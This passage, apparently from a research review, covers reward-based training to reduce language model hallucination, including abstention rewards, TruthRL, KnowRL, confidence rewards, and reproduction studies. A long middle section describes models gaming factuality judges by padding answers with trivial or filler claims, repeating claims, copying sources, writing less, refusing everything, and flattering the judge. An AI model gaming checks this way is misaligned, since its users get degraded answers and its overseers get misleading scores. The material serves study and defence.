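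Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination starts in pretraining. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. The proof assumes that the model's probabilities are well calibrated, as they usually are after pretraining. Later training could remove these errors by teaching the model to decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often doesn't, because developers choose models and methods by their scores on tests that reward guessing.

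That last step is an argument about incentives rather than a theorem. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the work, accepts that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. Training experiments provide more direct evidence because the score changes the model. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B with a reward of +1 for correct answers and −1 for everything else, including "I don't know". The share of questions it declined fell from 14.8% to zero, and its wrong answers rose from 53.1% to 63.3%. They cite *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song, Shi and Zhao, 2025) for the same concern about using right-or-wrong rewards to train models to reason.

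### How sure should a model be before it answers?

Let the reward be $c$ for a correct answer, $a$ for abstaining and $w$ for a wrong answer. If the model has probability $p$ of being right, answering beats abstaining when

$$p\,c + (1-p)\,w > a, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \frac{a-w}{c-w}$$

| Reward | Correct | "I don't know" | Wrong | Answer if $p$ is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
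| TruthRL | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1/2 |
| KnowRL | 2 | 1 | −1 | 2/3 |
| Penalty of 3 for errors | 1 | 0 | −3 | 3/4 |
| Binary RAR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

At Binary RAR's threshold of 1, answering never earns a higher expected reward than declining. Only the relative gaps between the three rewards matter. Subtracting 0.5 from KnowRL's values and dividing by 1.5 gives +1 for a correct answer, +1/3 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, so KnowRL's scheme is equivalent to TruthRL's with a small bonus for declining.

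The right threshold depends on how much harm an error does. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift. They propose stating the scoring rule in each question, so that a model can guess when errors carry no penalty and decline when the penalty is high. For a threshold $t$, the penalty for a wrong answer is $t/(1-t)$, which is 1 at $t = 1/2$ and 9 at $t = 0.9$.

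They tried this on four leading models of late 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5), using the 4,326 short factual questions of a benchmark called SimpleQA. They also tested a simple remedy for hallucination, in which the model answers twice and declines if the two answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, the remedy reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With the scoring rule stated, the remedy improved the score for every model at every penalty. (With no penalty, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of declining.)

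The models declined more often when the stated penalty was higher, but not often enough. Without the remedy, all four had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by declining every question. At a penalty of 3, a negative score means that less than 75% of the answers given were right. The instructions had made answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence, so stating a threshold doesn't make a model good at judging its own chances.

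### TruthRL: nothing for declining

TruthRL uses GRPO with rewards of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. Because GRPO compares each answer's reward with the group average, it applies the 1/2 threshold to every question separately. If a group of $G$ answers contains $n_c$ correct and $n_w$ wrong ones, its average reward is $(n_c - n_w)/G$, so declining beats the average exactly when wrong answers outnumber correct ones.

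Suppose that eight attempts at the question about Holm produce the wrong answer 1962 five times, the correct answer 1968 once and "I don't know" twice. The average reward is −0.5. The correct answer scores 1.5 above that average, each "I don't know" scores 0.5 above it, and each wrong answer scores 0.5 below it. Training therefore makes both 1968 and "I don't know" more likely, although Wei and colleagues describe groups with at least one correct answer as discouraging abstention.

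TruthRL's reward compares answers with a reference rather than relying on the model's own confidence, so it penalises consistent errors such as 1962. But the model can apply what it learns to new questions only if it has some internal sign that it is likely to be wrong.

Wei and colleagues trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions that comes with web pages, and tested on CRAG and three other question sets. Llama-3.3-70B judged whether answers matched the reference. The table gives averages over the four sets for Llama-3.1-8B, as percentages of all questions:

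| Training | From memory: right / wrong / declined | With retrieved documents: right / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 / 53.1 / 14.8 | 37.7 / 54.1 / 8.2 |
| SFT | 24.8 / 75.2 / 0.0 | 41.1 / 58.9 / 0.0 |
| R-Tuning | 19.9 / 33.5 / 46.6 | 40.1 / 48.8 / 11.1 |
| RL, right-or-wrong reward | 36.7 / 63.3 / 0.0 | 52.2 / 47.7 / 0.1 |
| TruthRL | 31.0 / 20.5 / 48.5 | 44.4 / 18.8 / 36.8 |

R-Tuning is SFT that replaces the reference answer with "I don't know" for questions the model failed in all 256 attempts. When answering from memory, the R-Tuning model declined about as often as TruthRL but got far fewer questions right, so it was worse at choosing which ones to decline. It also generalised badly to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where it declined 91.3% of questions. TruthRL declined 2.7% of them and slightly raised accuracy, from 83.0% to 84.6%.

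TruthRL had a mixed effect on correct answers. Llama gave more of them with documents, but slightly fewer from memory. For the other main model, Qwen2.5-7B, correct answers fell from 22.7% to 18.6% from memory and from 38.6% to 37.6% with documents, while wrong answers fell by more than 30 points both times. Training with the right-or-wrong reward is a stricter comparison, since its results show how many questions the same training could have got right. With documents, Llama gave 7.8 points fewer correct answers under TruthRL than under the right-or-wrong reward, and 28.9 points fewer wrong ones. That is a good trade if avoiding a wrong answer is worth as much as giving a correct one.

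Larger models gained less. TruthRL cut Llama-3.3-70B's average errors from 28.6% to 21.0%, with almost no change in correct answers. Online training also seems to matter, because DPO left the smaller Llama's error rate at 51.1%, and repeated rounds lowered it to 31.7% at best before it rose again.

### Is zero the best value?

Wei and colleagues also trained Llama with a penalty or a bonus for declining. These are the results on CRAG with documents:

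| Reward for declining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1/4 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 |
| 0 | 1/2 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 |
| +0.5 | 3/4 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 |

They conclude that a reward of zero for declining works best, but their main score, right answers minus wrong ones, also counts declining as zero. If the score instead adds half a point for each declined question, the model trained with the +0.5 bonus beats the zero-reward model, 51.6 to 49.2. One result supports the zero reward even when the score doesn't match it. If the score subtracts half a point for each declined question, the zero-reward model still beats the model trained with that penalty, 25.2 to 23.1.

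Another variant gave the model +1 for declining questions that it had failed in all 256 attempts before training. This lowered the average score from 25.6 to 23.2. Wei and colleagues suspect that those attempts no longer showed what the model knew, because its abilities changed during training.

The grader can matter more than the reward values. When a simple rule-based check replaced the language model that graded answers during training, the model declined about 96% of CRAG questions and got practically none right. A likely reason is that the rule rejected correct answers with unexpected wording. If a grader rejects a share $e$ of correct answers, the chance of earning the reward falls from $p$ to $p(1-e)$, and the threshold rises to

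$$p > \frac{1}{2(1-e)}$$

With $e = 0.3$, a model should answer only if it is at least 71% sure. With $e = 0.5$, even a model that is certain gains nothing on average by answering.

### KnowRL: a bonus for declining and for true reasoning

KnowRL, from Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, is meant for models that write long reasoning before a short answer. Its GRPO reward adds three parts:

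- **Format:** +1 if the output separates reasoning from answer correctly, and −1 if not.
- **Correctness:** +2 for a correct answer, +1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer.
- **Facts:** the share of claims in the reasoning that an external knowledge source supports, from 0 to 1.

GPT-4o-mini checks both the answer and the claims. The fact score doesn't change the 2/3 threshold if the reasoning is equally well supported whether the model answers or declines. But Amatya and colleagues describe the score as applying only to wrong answers. In that case it reduces the penalty for a wrong guess, and a score of 0.5 lowers the threshold to 0.6.

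Ren and colleagues tested two 7-billion-parameter reasoning models on 300 questions from SimpleQA. They report that errors by one of them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, fell by 20.3 percentage points. Converting their percentages into numbers of questions shows where those errors went:

| Reward | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 5 | 234 | 61 |
| Format | 6 | 222 | 72 |
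| Format, facts | 6 | 242 | 52 |
| Format, correctness | 6 | 182 | 112 |
| All three (KnowRL) | 5 | 173 | 122 |
| All three, but −1 for declining | 3 | 236 | 61 |

The model got five questions right both before and after training, so the whole improvement came from declining 61 more questions. That is useful, but the model was still wrong on 173 of the 178 questions it answered.

Nearly all of the effect came from rewarding "I don't know". Rewarding true reasoning without the correctness term slightly increased errors. When Ren and colleagues ran TruthRL, which has no fact reward, the same model got 4 questions right, got 183 wrong and declined 113, almost the same as KnowRL. The fact reward made more difference on 300 questions in Chinese. Adding it to the other two parts raised correct answers from 12 to 20, but also raised wrong ones from 123 to 175, because the model declined less.

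The drop in correct answers is clearer in a second evaluation, which averaged results over five randomly sampled answers per question. On the Chinese questions, the other model, Skywork-OR1-7B, gave fewer wrong answers, down from 57.9% to 28.4%, but its correct answers also fell, from 7.1% to 3.3%. Results on harder reasoning tests varied. On GPQA, the graduate-level science questions, Skywork's score rose from 37.4% to 42.4% and DeepSeek's fell from 40.9% to 36.9% in the single-answer evaluation, though both improved in the five-answer one.

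### Refusing everything

A reward for declining some questions also rewards a model for declining all of them. If a model would answer a share $q$ of questions correctly, answering every question gives it an average of $3q - 1$ from KnowRL's correctness term, while declining every question gives it 1. Declining everything is therefore better whenever $q$ is below 2/3, unless the model can tell which questions it knows.

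Amatya and colleagues saw this happen. Their five runs differed in whether the model first went through SFT (the "cold start" that KnowRL's recipe calls for) and in the training settings, because the released code uses a learning rate ten times the one in the paper:

| Run | Declined, first fifth of training | Declined, last fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Cold start, paper's settings | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| No cold start, paper's settings | 7.2% | 96.8% |
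| The same, with the fact score repaired | 7.4% | 98.3% |
| No cold start, released settings | 65.2% | 100.0% |
| Cold start, released settings | 0.9% | 98.4% |

The repair fixed a formatting fault in the released code that had hidden part of the reasoning from the fact checker and left two fifths of responses with no facts to check. It didn't prevent the collapse, which depended on the cold start and the learning rate.

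The first run followed the published recipe and avoided collapse, as the paper had reported. But it hardly declined at all, so none of the five runs learned to decline selectively. Its average reward settled at about −0.64, whereas a model that always declines gets at least 0 under the published formula, even if its format is wrong every time. The model could therefore have raised its reward simply by always declining, and with longer or faster training it might well have learned to do so.

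Once a model declines in every sample, GRPO can do little to correct it, because the group contains no correct answer that earned a higher reward. TruthRL probably avoided this partly because, when given documents, the untrained Llama was already right on about 53% of the CRAG questions it attempted, just above the 1/2 threshold.

KnowRL's released model shows how a standard metric can conceal the problem. Amatya and colleagues tested it on 500 SimpleQA questions:

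| | Before KnowRL | After KnowRL |
|---|---|---|
| Declined | 10.2% | 93.0% |
| Attempted | 449 | 35 |
| Right | 9 | 2 |
| Right, share of attempted | 2.00% | 5.71% |
| Right, share of all 500 | 1.8% | 0.4% |

The reported score counts only attempted questions, so it nearly tripled even though the number of correct answers fell from nine to two. The model's apparent improvement at choosing which questions to answer could also be luck. A model that picked 35 questions at random, with a 2% chance of answering each correctly, would get at least two right about 15% of the time.

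### Rewards for stated confidence

Instead of choosing between an answer and "I don't know", a model can answer and state how likely it is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) train models to do this in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. Wei and colleagues give the reward as

$$r = y - (q - y)^2$$

where $y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the model's stated confidence. The squared term, known as the Brier score, penalises confidence that doesn't match the result. If the true chance of being right is $p$, the expected reward is

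$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)\,q^2$$

The expected reward is highest at $q = p$, so the model does best by stating its actual chance of being right. A model with a 20% chance of being right gets 0.04 on average if it states 20%, but −0.45 if it states 90%. When $q = p$, the expected reward is $p^2$, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

Wei and colleagues list a similar method, SaySelf, with the reward $1 - 2(y-q)^2$. That formula gives a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence a reward of 1, the same as a correct answer with full confidence. Damani and colleagues' formula gives the same wrong answer 0 because it rewards correctness separately.

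Wei and colleagues object that even a perfectly calibrated model will state falsehoods if it always answers. But an application could set its own confidence threshold and hide answers that fall below it, so one model could serve both a quiz game and a medical reference. TruthRL instead builds a single threshold into the model during training. The confidence approach depends on the stated numbers staying accurate on unfamiliar questions, and on the application or the reader heeding them.

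### Which numbers belong together

A fair comparison needs at least the shares of all questions that a model got right, got wrong and declined, before and after training. Any single score that combines these shares favours a particular amount of guessing. Accuracy over all questions favours answering everything, while accuracy over attempted questions favours declining all but the surest ones. Subtracting the share wrong from the share right gives −6.2% for KnowRL's released model and −86.2% for its starting point, but a model that never answers would score 0%, higher than both.

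SimpleQA's usual compromise is $F$, the harmonic mean of accuracy over all $N$ questions and accuracy over the $A$ attempted ones. With $C$ correct answers, it simplifies to

$$F = \frac{2C}{N + A}$$

This does reveal the problem with KnowRL's released model, whose $F$ falls from 1.9% to 0.7%. But attempting one more question raises $F$ on average whenever the chance of being right exceeds $C/(N+A)$, which is half of $F$. A model with an $F$ of 6% can therefore expect to raise its score by guessing whenever it has more than a 3% chance of being right.

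In Amatya and colleagues' common test, for example, their FactGRPO model had an $F$ of 6.6% on 1,000 SimpleQA questions, compared with 5.7% for the untrained Llama-3.1-8B. It got 5.2% of questions right instead of 3.4%, but it also got about 53% wrong instead of 15%, because it declined half as often. Their FLAME model declined more questions than the untrained model. Its accuracy on attempted questions rose from 18.1% to 21.5%, but it got slightly fewer right overall.

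The number of questions behind each percentage helps explain a change in these shares, since a precision of 5.71% can rest on two correct answers. So does accuracy when the model has to answer every question, which shows, as it did for Binary RAR, whether a model that declines more often has also lost knowledge.

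## How do models exploit automatic factuality judges, and what limits it?

An automatic judge scores only some of what makes an answer good, so training can raise the score without improving the answer. Under factuality rewards, models have learned to say less, pad answers with true but useless claims, copy their sources and write in a style the judge scores highly. Most defences stopped one of these exploits but still allowed another. The best results so far came from changing which sentences earn reward rather than adding a penalty to a flawed score.

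Inger Holm's biography shows how much a model can gain. It has seven supported claims out of ten, and one of its errors is the year she became director. The table compares several rewrites. The last column is the main term of FactGRPO's reward:

| Version | Supported / total claims | Precision | F1@20 | $S/(T+1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7 / 10 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| Sentence 1 only | 3 / 3 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.75 |
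| Without sentence 4 | 7 / 8 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| The same, plus five trivial claims | 12 / 13 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| The same, with each supported claim stated twice | 14 / 15 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| The same, plus ten filler claims | 17 / 18 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Without sentence 4, year corrected | 8 / 8 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.89 |

The three padded versions still give the wrong year, but all of them score higher than the corrected biography on F1@20. The one with filler claims also scores slightly higher on FactGRPO's term (0.895 to 0.889). The corrected biography scores highest on precision, tied with a single sentence.

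### How training amplifies a checker's mistakes

A checker that makes few mistakes on ordinary answers can make many on the answers that training produces. Suppose a model knows nothing about a subject, and every claim it makes about that subject is false. It states 99% of these claims plainly, and the checker wrongly accepts 2% of them. It cites an invented source for the other 1%, and the checker accepts half of those. The checker therefore accepts about 2.5% of the false claims, an error rate that would look excellent in an audit.

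Now suppose each round of training keeps only the claims the checker accepts and teaches the model to imitate them. Claims with an invented source make up 20% of the model's output after one round and 86% after two. By then the checker, which hasn't changed, accepts 43% of the model's false claims.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives a general explanation of how models exploit rewards. A reward reduces many qualities to one number, so a sound answer and a fabricated one can get the same score, and training favours whichever is easier to produce.

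Reward models that score claims from their own knowledge can overrate unfamiliar content. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found that the less familiar an answer's content was to a standard reward model, the more the model overrated it. They attribute this to highly rated training examples containing facts the reward model cannot verify. Their "conservative" remedy arranges the training data so that all the unfamiliar examples have low rewards. The reward model then learns to score anything unfamiliar low, and in their tests it no longer overrated such answers.

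The remedy replaces wrong acceptances with wrong rejections, which do less harm, but it doesn't teach the reward model any facts. Checkers that count every claim without evidence as unsupported already err toward rejection. That may be why the documented exploits of VeriScore mostly involve true claims of little use rather than false ones.

### Saying less

Chen and colleagues point out that a response with one correct fact gets the same perfect precision score as a response with fifty correct facts, and is far easier to write. In the extreme case, a model declines every question, as happened in most of the KnowRL reruns.

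Chen and colleagues kept their model from writing less during DPO training by pairing only answers of similar length, but the model still became less helpful. Two answers of equal length can differ in how many safe, general statements they contain, and ranking them by precision will tend to favour the one with more such statements.

The usual defence in online training is the KL penalty. A strong enough penalty kept Binary RAR's answers informative, but shorter answers still earn more reward.

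Penalising errors can also make a model too cautious. *Baichuan-M3* (2026) describes this in a medical model from the Chinese company Baichuan. The model's main reward, $R_{\text{task}}$, is a score from 0 to 1 that a judge computes from a list of criteria. When the team added a fixed penalty for hallucinated claims, errors became rarer but medical reasoning deteriorated badly. The team then made the penalty depend on how good the answer already was:

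$$R = R_{\text{task}} - \lambda H, \qquad \lambda = \sigma\!\left(10 \cdot \frac{R_{\text{task}} - 0.85}{0.2}\right)$$

Here $H$ is the weighted share of claims that a search-based checker refutes or can't settle. The factor $\lambda$ is about 0.01 at a task score of 0.75, 0.5 at 0.85 and 0.99 at 0.95. A model can therefore learn to write better answers with almost no penalty at first, but has to make them accurate as its task score rises.

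Refuted claims fell from 4.7% to 2.5% and unsettled ones from 3.6% to 2.1%, compared with training without a factuality reward. The score on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, fell only from 66.2 to 65.1. When errors are common, however, a higher task score can lower the total reward under this formula. If $H$ is 0.2, raising the task score from 0.80 to 0.90 lowers the total reward from 0.78 to 0.72. This matters little at the error rates Baichuan reports.

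### Trivial truths

Most checkers give full credit to statements that would be true of almost any subject of the same kind. In one biography that Amatya and colleagues examined, VeriScore accepted the claim that garden designers design and plan gardens.

In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) exclude such statements from the reward by calling the checker once more, to test whether the question alone, without any documents, supports the sentence. If the question is about a song, it already supports "The song was released", so that sentence earns nothing. When they removed this rule, the share of such empty sentences rose from 13.3% to 19.1%. The error rate in the model's own sentences also doubled on one set of expert questions, from 3.7% to 7.5%.

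The rule is narrow, though. It wouldn't catch the claim that garden designers consider the climate, because that claim doesn't follow from a question about one designer.

### Filler claims

In an early FactGRPO experiment, Chen and colleagues asked the model who Leon Wildes was. Wildes was the immigration lawyer who fought John Lennon's deportation. The model answered that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and instead gave a long series of correct facts about immigration law. The answer therefore scored well for both precision and detail.

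Amatya and colleagues found the same behaviour when they ran FactGRPO without the relevance judge. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model said it had no information about him and then described garden designers in general, naming Gertrude Jekyll and Piet Oudolf. The answer scored 0 for relevance and 0.93 for factuality, which is the score thirteen claims would give if all were supported.

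Other answers drifted in different directions:

- **Shaolin, a humorist:** the Shaolin Temple in China (0.84).
- **Alexandre Hohagen:** the origins of his first name and surname (0.75).
- **Kubota Beisen, an artist:** Japanese art of the same period (0.74).
- **Rangi Te Kanawa:** the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa (0.67).

The reward probably didn't cause the model to write filler, because the untrained model also does this. But answers with more filler claims received higher rewards on average, so the reward didn't discourage it.

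FactGRPO tries to discourage padding by adding a bonus of 0.1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference. Suppose the judge approves of Holm's biography without its last sentence and rejects the version with ten filler claims, which might be about mosses in general. The relevant version scores $7/9 + 0.1 = 0.878$, but the padded one still scores higher, at $17/19 = 0.895$. Eight filler claims would be enough to outscore the relevant version. If F1@20 replaced FactGRPO's term, the gap would be much wider, with 0.60 for the relevant version and 0.89 for the padded one. The bonus would be large enough only with plain precision, where the relevant version would score 0.975 and the padded one 0.944.

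With enough filler, $S/(T+1)$ can get as close to 1 as the model likes. To make padding unprofitable however long it is, the bonus must therefore be at least

$$1 - \frac{S}{T+1}$$

where $S$ and $T$ are the counts for the relevant answer. For Holm this is 0.22. For a person the model knows nothing about it is 1, because an honest answer contains no claims at all. The incentive to drift is strongest exactly where "I don't know" would be the best answer.

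The evidence is mixed on whether it helps to give a bonus to answers that a relevance judge approves. In Chen and colleagues' ablation, the bonus restored helpfulness. Amatya and colleagues found no measurable benefit when they added it in a rerun. The judge approved about a third of the answers, so the bonus added only 0.03 to an average reward of about 0.3. The rerun used about a tenth of the original training, so it is weak evidence against the bonus.

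A more direct defence would reward only claims that are both supported and relevant, but this needs reliable relevance labels. In Amatya and colleagues' human audit, annotators agreed with 99% of a language model's decisions to keep a claim as relevant, but with only 55% of its decisions to remove one. A reward based on these labels would discourage filler, but also many useful details.

### Repeated claims

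If a checker counts near-duplicates separately, as VeriScore did with the community leader, saying the same true thing twice dilutes an error.

*Baichuan-M3* groups claims by similarity of meaning and checks one representative from each group, so rewording a claim no longer adds to the count. Each representative $c$ then gets a weight

$$w(c) = \max_j \cos(c, s_j)$$

where $s_j$ are the sentences of the answer, and the cosine measures how similar two texts are in meaning. $H$ is the weight of the failed claims divided by the total weight.

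The team says these weights concentrate the penalty on core errors, but the formula compares claims with the answer, not the question. A filler sentence that states a single fact is nearly identical to the claim extracted from it, so that claim should get almost full weight. The weighting may reduce the influence of fragments split off from complicated sentences, but it is unlikely to stop a model from drifting into unrelated topics such as immigration law.

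Grouping by meaning can also merge claims that differ in an important detail. The team says its store of earlier verdicts, which it searches in a similar way, may treat two slightly different drug doses as the same claim. If the grouping makes the same mistake, the checker could verify the right dose and never check the wrong one.

The experiments compare a fixed penalty with a combination of grouping, weights and a variable penalty. The combination worked better, but the experiments don't isolate the effect of removing duplicates.

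### Copying the source text

When a model answers from documents in its prompt, researchers often reward the share of its sentences that the documents support. The easiest way to write a supported sentence is to copy one from the documents. In 2023, Roit and colleagues saw their summaries reuse more of the article's wording, and Pham and colleagues later studied the problem in detail.

They count a sentence as copied if at least half of its words lie in verbatim matches of five words or more, and as authored otherwise. In one dataset with human labels, the documents failed to support 12.2% of authored sentences and only 1.9% of copied ones. Let $s_a$ and $s_c$ be the support rates of authored and copied sentences, and $\rho$ the share of sentences that are copied. The reward is then

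$$R = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a)$$

With those human labels, an answer without copying would average 0.878 and a fully copied one 0.981, so copying raises the reward even if the model's own sentences become no more reliable.

Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on this reward in several ways. The table gives results on ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions. All figures except the word counts are percentages, and the last column is the share of expected short answers that the model's text contains:

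| Training | Reward | Words | Text copied | Declined | Empty sentences | Expected answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 73.5 | 38.8 | 6.1 | 21.5 | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 13.7 | 72.8 | 0.0 | 18.1 | 27.6 |
| GRPO, KL penalty | 92.3 | 60.0 | 39.2 | 14.7 | 28.5 | 41.8 |
| GRPO, copy penalty | 92.0 | 36.9 | 11.8 | 64.5 | 67.4 | 20.2 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 55.7 | 53.4 | 1.7 | 16.9 | 41.8 |
| DPO, pairs with equal copying | 90.4 | 59.7 | 44.9 | 6.1 | 21.5 | 43.8 |

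With GRPO alone, the model earned an almost perfect reward by writing 14-word answers that were mostly copied. Adding the KL penalty held the amount of copying at its original level, but the model declined to answer more than twice as often and wrote more empty sentences. In a larger comparison, both Llama models copied more despite the KL penalty. Penalising copying directly worked worst, because the model declined to answer nearly two thirds of the questions.

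Matching the two answers in each DPO pair on how much they copy had the mildest side effects, but the model still copied more than before and its answers became about a fifth shorter. Like length matching, this matching removes an obvious difference between the better and worse answers but doesn't change the criterion used to rank them.

GRPO adds to the problem because it gives every sentence in an answer the same advantage. In sampled answers, it would have made 72.0% of the copied sentences more likely, compared with 75.5% of the supported sentences that the model wrote itself.

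Pham and colleagues instead propose authored-sentence credit. A sentence gets a reward only if it is authored, isn't empty and is supported by the documents, and the reward increases with the checker's confidence in that support. Each sentence gets its own advantage, calculated by comparing it with every sentence in the eight answers sampled for the question. A sentence that fails any of the three tests always has the lowest advantage in the group, and training makes it less likely whenever another sentence gets credit.

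The team trained four models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and tested each on five datasets, three of which were not used in training. In all 20 combinations, the models made fewer errors in their own sentences and wrote more supported ones. The median drop in error rate was 38%, and the median rise in the number of these supported sentences was 46%. Copying, empty sentences and refusals all became less common.

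Three simpler methods cut the error rate by 31% to 36%, nearly as much as authored-sentence credit did. On every model, at least one of them had a lower average error rate than that reward, but only with more copying or many more refusals. The main advantage of authored-sentence credit is that the models kept writing their own answers.

A judge from a different model family than the training checker measured the errors, so the results don't depend only on that checker. Human annotators also found that the share of unsupported sentences fell from 33.2% to 24.8% on one set of questions. In a blind comparison of 75 pairs of answers, annotators preferred the trained model's answer 22 times and the untrained model's 12 times. That difference could be chance, but the comparison shows no sign that quality suffered.

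Under authored-sentence credit, a close paraphrase counts as authored, although such near-copies became rarer in 17 of the 20 combinations. The reward also gives nothing for declining, so the models declined less often even when the documents didn't contain the answer. In those cases, the judge preferred the untrained model's refusals. Pham and colleagues note that plain support rewards already suit applications where verbatim quotation is preferred.

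### Pleasing the judge

Language models that judge whole answers tend to favour certain styles. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and length among the features that models exploit. It also introduces a testbed that builds known biases into a judge so researchers can study how each one leads to reward hacking.

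Models can exploit a judge even when it has a reference answer to compare against. In *MEMENTO*, Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions about whole books, and in early runs it frequently exploited the judge that marked its short answers. They added a screen for hedging, ambiguity, special tokens and excessive length. An answer that fails the screen loses its entire reward, so no other reward term can make up for the loss. In FactGRPO, by contrast, filler can make up for the loss of the small relevance bonus. Zhang, Hwang and colleagues used a different and much larger judge for the final tests, but both judges are Qwen3 models, so they may share some weaknesses.

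In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at the data company Scale AI measured how much the choice of training judge matters. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions. Each question had a list of criteria, such as facts to mention, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that a judge marked as met. The judge was either GPT-4o-mini, which KnowRL also uses, or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the judges' verdicts but did not affect training.

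Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about 10% of the medical criteria. During training, all three panel members rejected a rising share of the criteria the model had newly begun to earn credit for, from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the stronger judge, this share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes, though the weaker one made about seven times as many. In 36% of the mistakes, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion. In 35% it inferred something the answer didn't state, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. Claim checkers face similar decisions, for example when a web page confirms that someone won a medal but not the year.

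A better judge solved only part of the problem. After a model was trained on medical questions with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the panel of three models compared its answers with the untrained model's. When the panel applied the criteria, it preferred the trained model's answers for 85.8% of prompts. Without the criteria, it preferred the untrained model's answers for 78.4% of prompts. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

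Mahmoud and colleagues think the criteria may explain this. About 90% of the criteria's weight rewarded answers for containing something, and less than 9% rewarded them for being correct or for leaving something out. This explanation fits the longer answers and the rise in incorrect claims, but they didn't test it by changing the weights. They also trained only once per setting.

Other teams change the criteria during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each step, so that a fixed template is less likely to satisfy them. *Baichuan-M3* adds criteria for faults that have become common in the model's recent answers, and removes them once the faults disappear. This can supply a missing criterion, such as a penalty for false statements, if someone notices the fault, whereas random dropout can't.

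Evaluating with a separate judge doesn't remove the incentive to exploit the training judge, but it can reveal the exploitation if the two judges measure different things. For FactGRPO, comparisons by GPT-4o exposed the irrelevant answers, while a second version of VeriScore could not.

Scores from an independent judge can also show when to stop training. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with GPT-4o-mini, the training reward kept rising until the end or nearly the end, while the panel's scores peaked much earlier. On HealthBench, the medical model lost a quarter of its improvement between steps 200 and 450. The team also found a warning sign that needs no second judge. They had the model write answers with the criteria in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers were under the model when the criteria were removed. In every run, that gap stopped narrowing within 100 training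 steps of the panel's peak.

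## Do the reported gains hold up when others repeat the work?

The reported gains hold up only in part. In an October 2026 study, Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce FLAME, FactAlign, KnowRL, FactGRPO and FAITH, and recovered some of the original gains, though most were smaller. When they applied all five to the same model, almost nothing improved significantly. Several of the reruns used much less training than the originals, so the study is better evidence about how the field measures factuality than about what the methods can achieve.

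### FAITH

*FAITH* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to answer short questions using prompts that describe the model's own knowledge. Before training, the model writes six answers to each training question, each with a different worked example in the prompt. *FAITH* counts the model as having the knowledge if at least one answer is correct, and as "honest" if all six mean the same thing, although the second test measures only consistency.

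If a model is asked six times when Inger Holm became director and answers 1962 every time, it therefore lacks the knowledge but is honest. If it answers 1962 five times and gives the correct year, 1968, once, it has the knowledge but isn't honest. Together, the two tests define four knowledge states.

SFT then trains the model on the question, the state and the reference answer, and PPO trains it further. When the finished system answers a new question, a second model predicts the state and a third revises the answer after reading three Wikipedia passages. The PPO reward is

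$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] + u(s), \qquad u(s) \in \{+2, +1, -1, -2\}$$

where $s$ is the knowledge state. Dong and colleagues add $u(s)$ because a reward for correctness alone can encourage guessing. But the state belongs to the question, so $u(s)$ is the same for every answer to it. A correct answer earns one point more than a wrong one, and "I don't know" earns exactly as much as a wrong one. As printed, the formula gives the model no more reason to decline than ordinary accuracy does.

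PPO also contributed little to the published results. On three question sets, Llama-3-8B correctly answered 61.5% of the questions it knew after ordinary SFT and 74.3% with the full method. Of those 12.8 points, adding the knowledge state to SFT accounted for 10.8, PPO for 1.5 and the revision step for 0.5.

### The original experiments, repeated

Amatya and colleagues first tried to rebuild each experiment as its inventors had run it, using released code, data and models where these existed. The table compares the published changes with theirs, in percentage points except for the win rate:

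| Method and measure | Published | Repeated |
|---|---|---|
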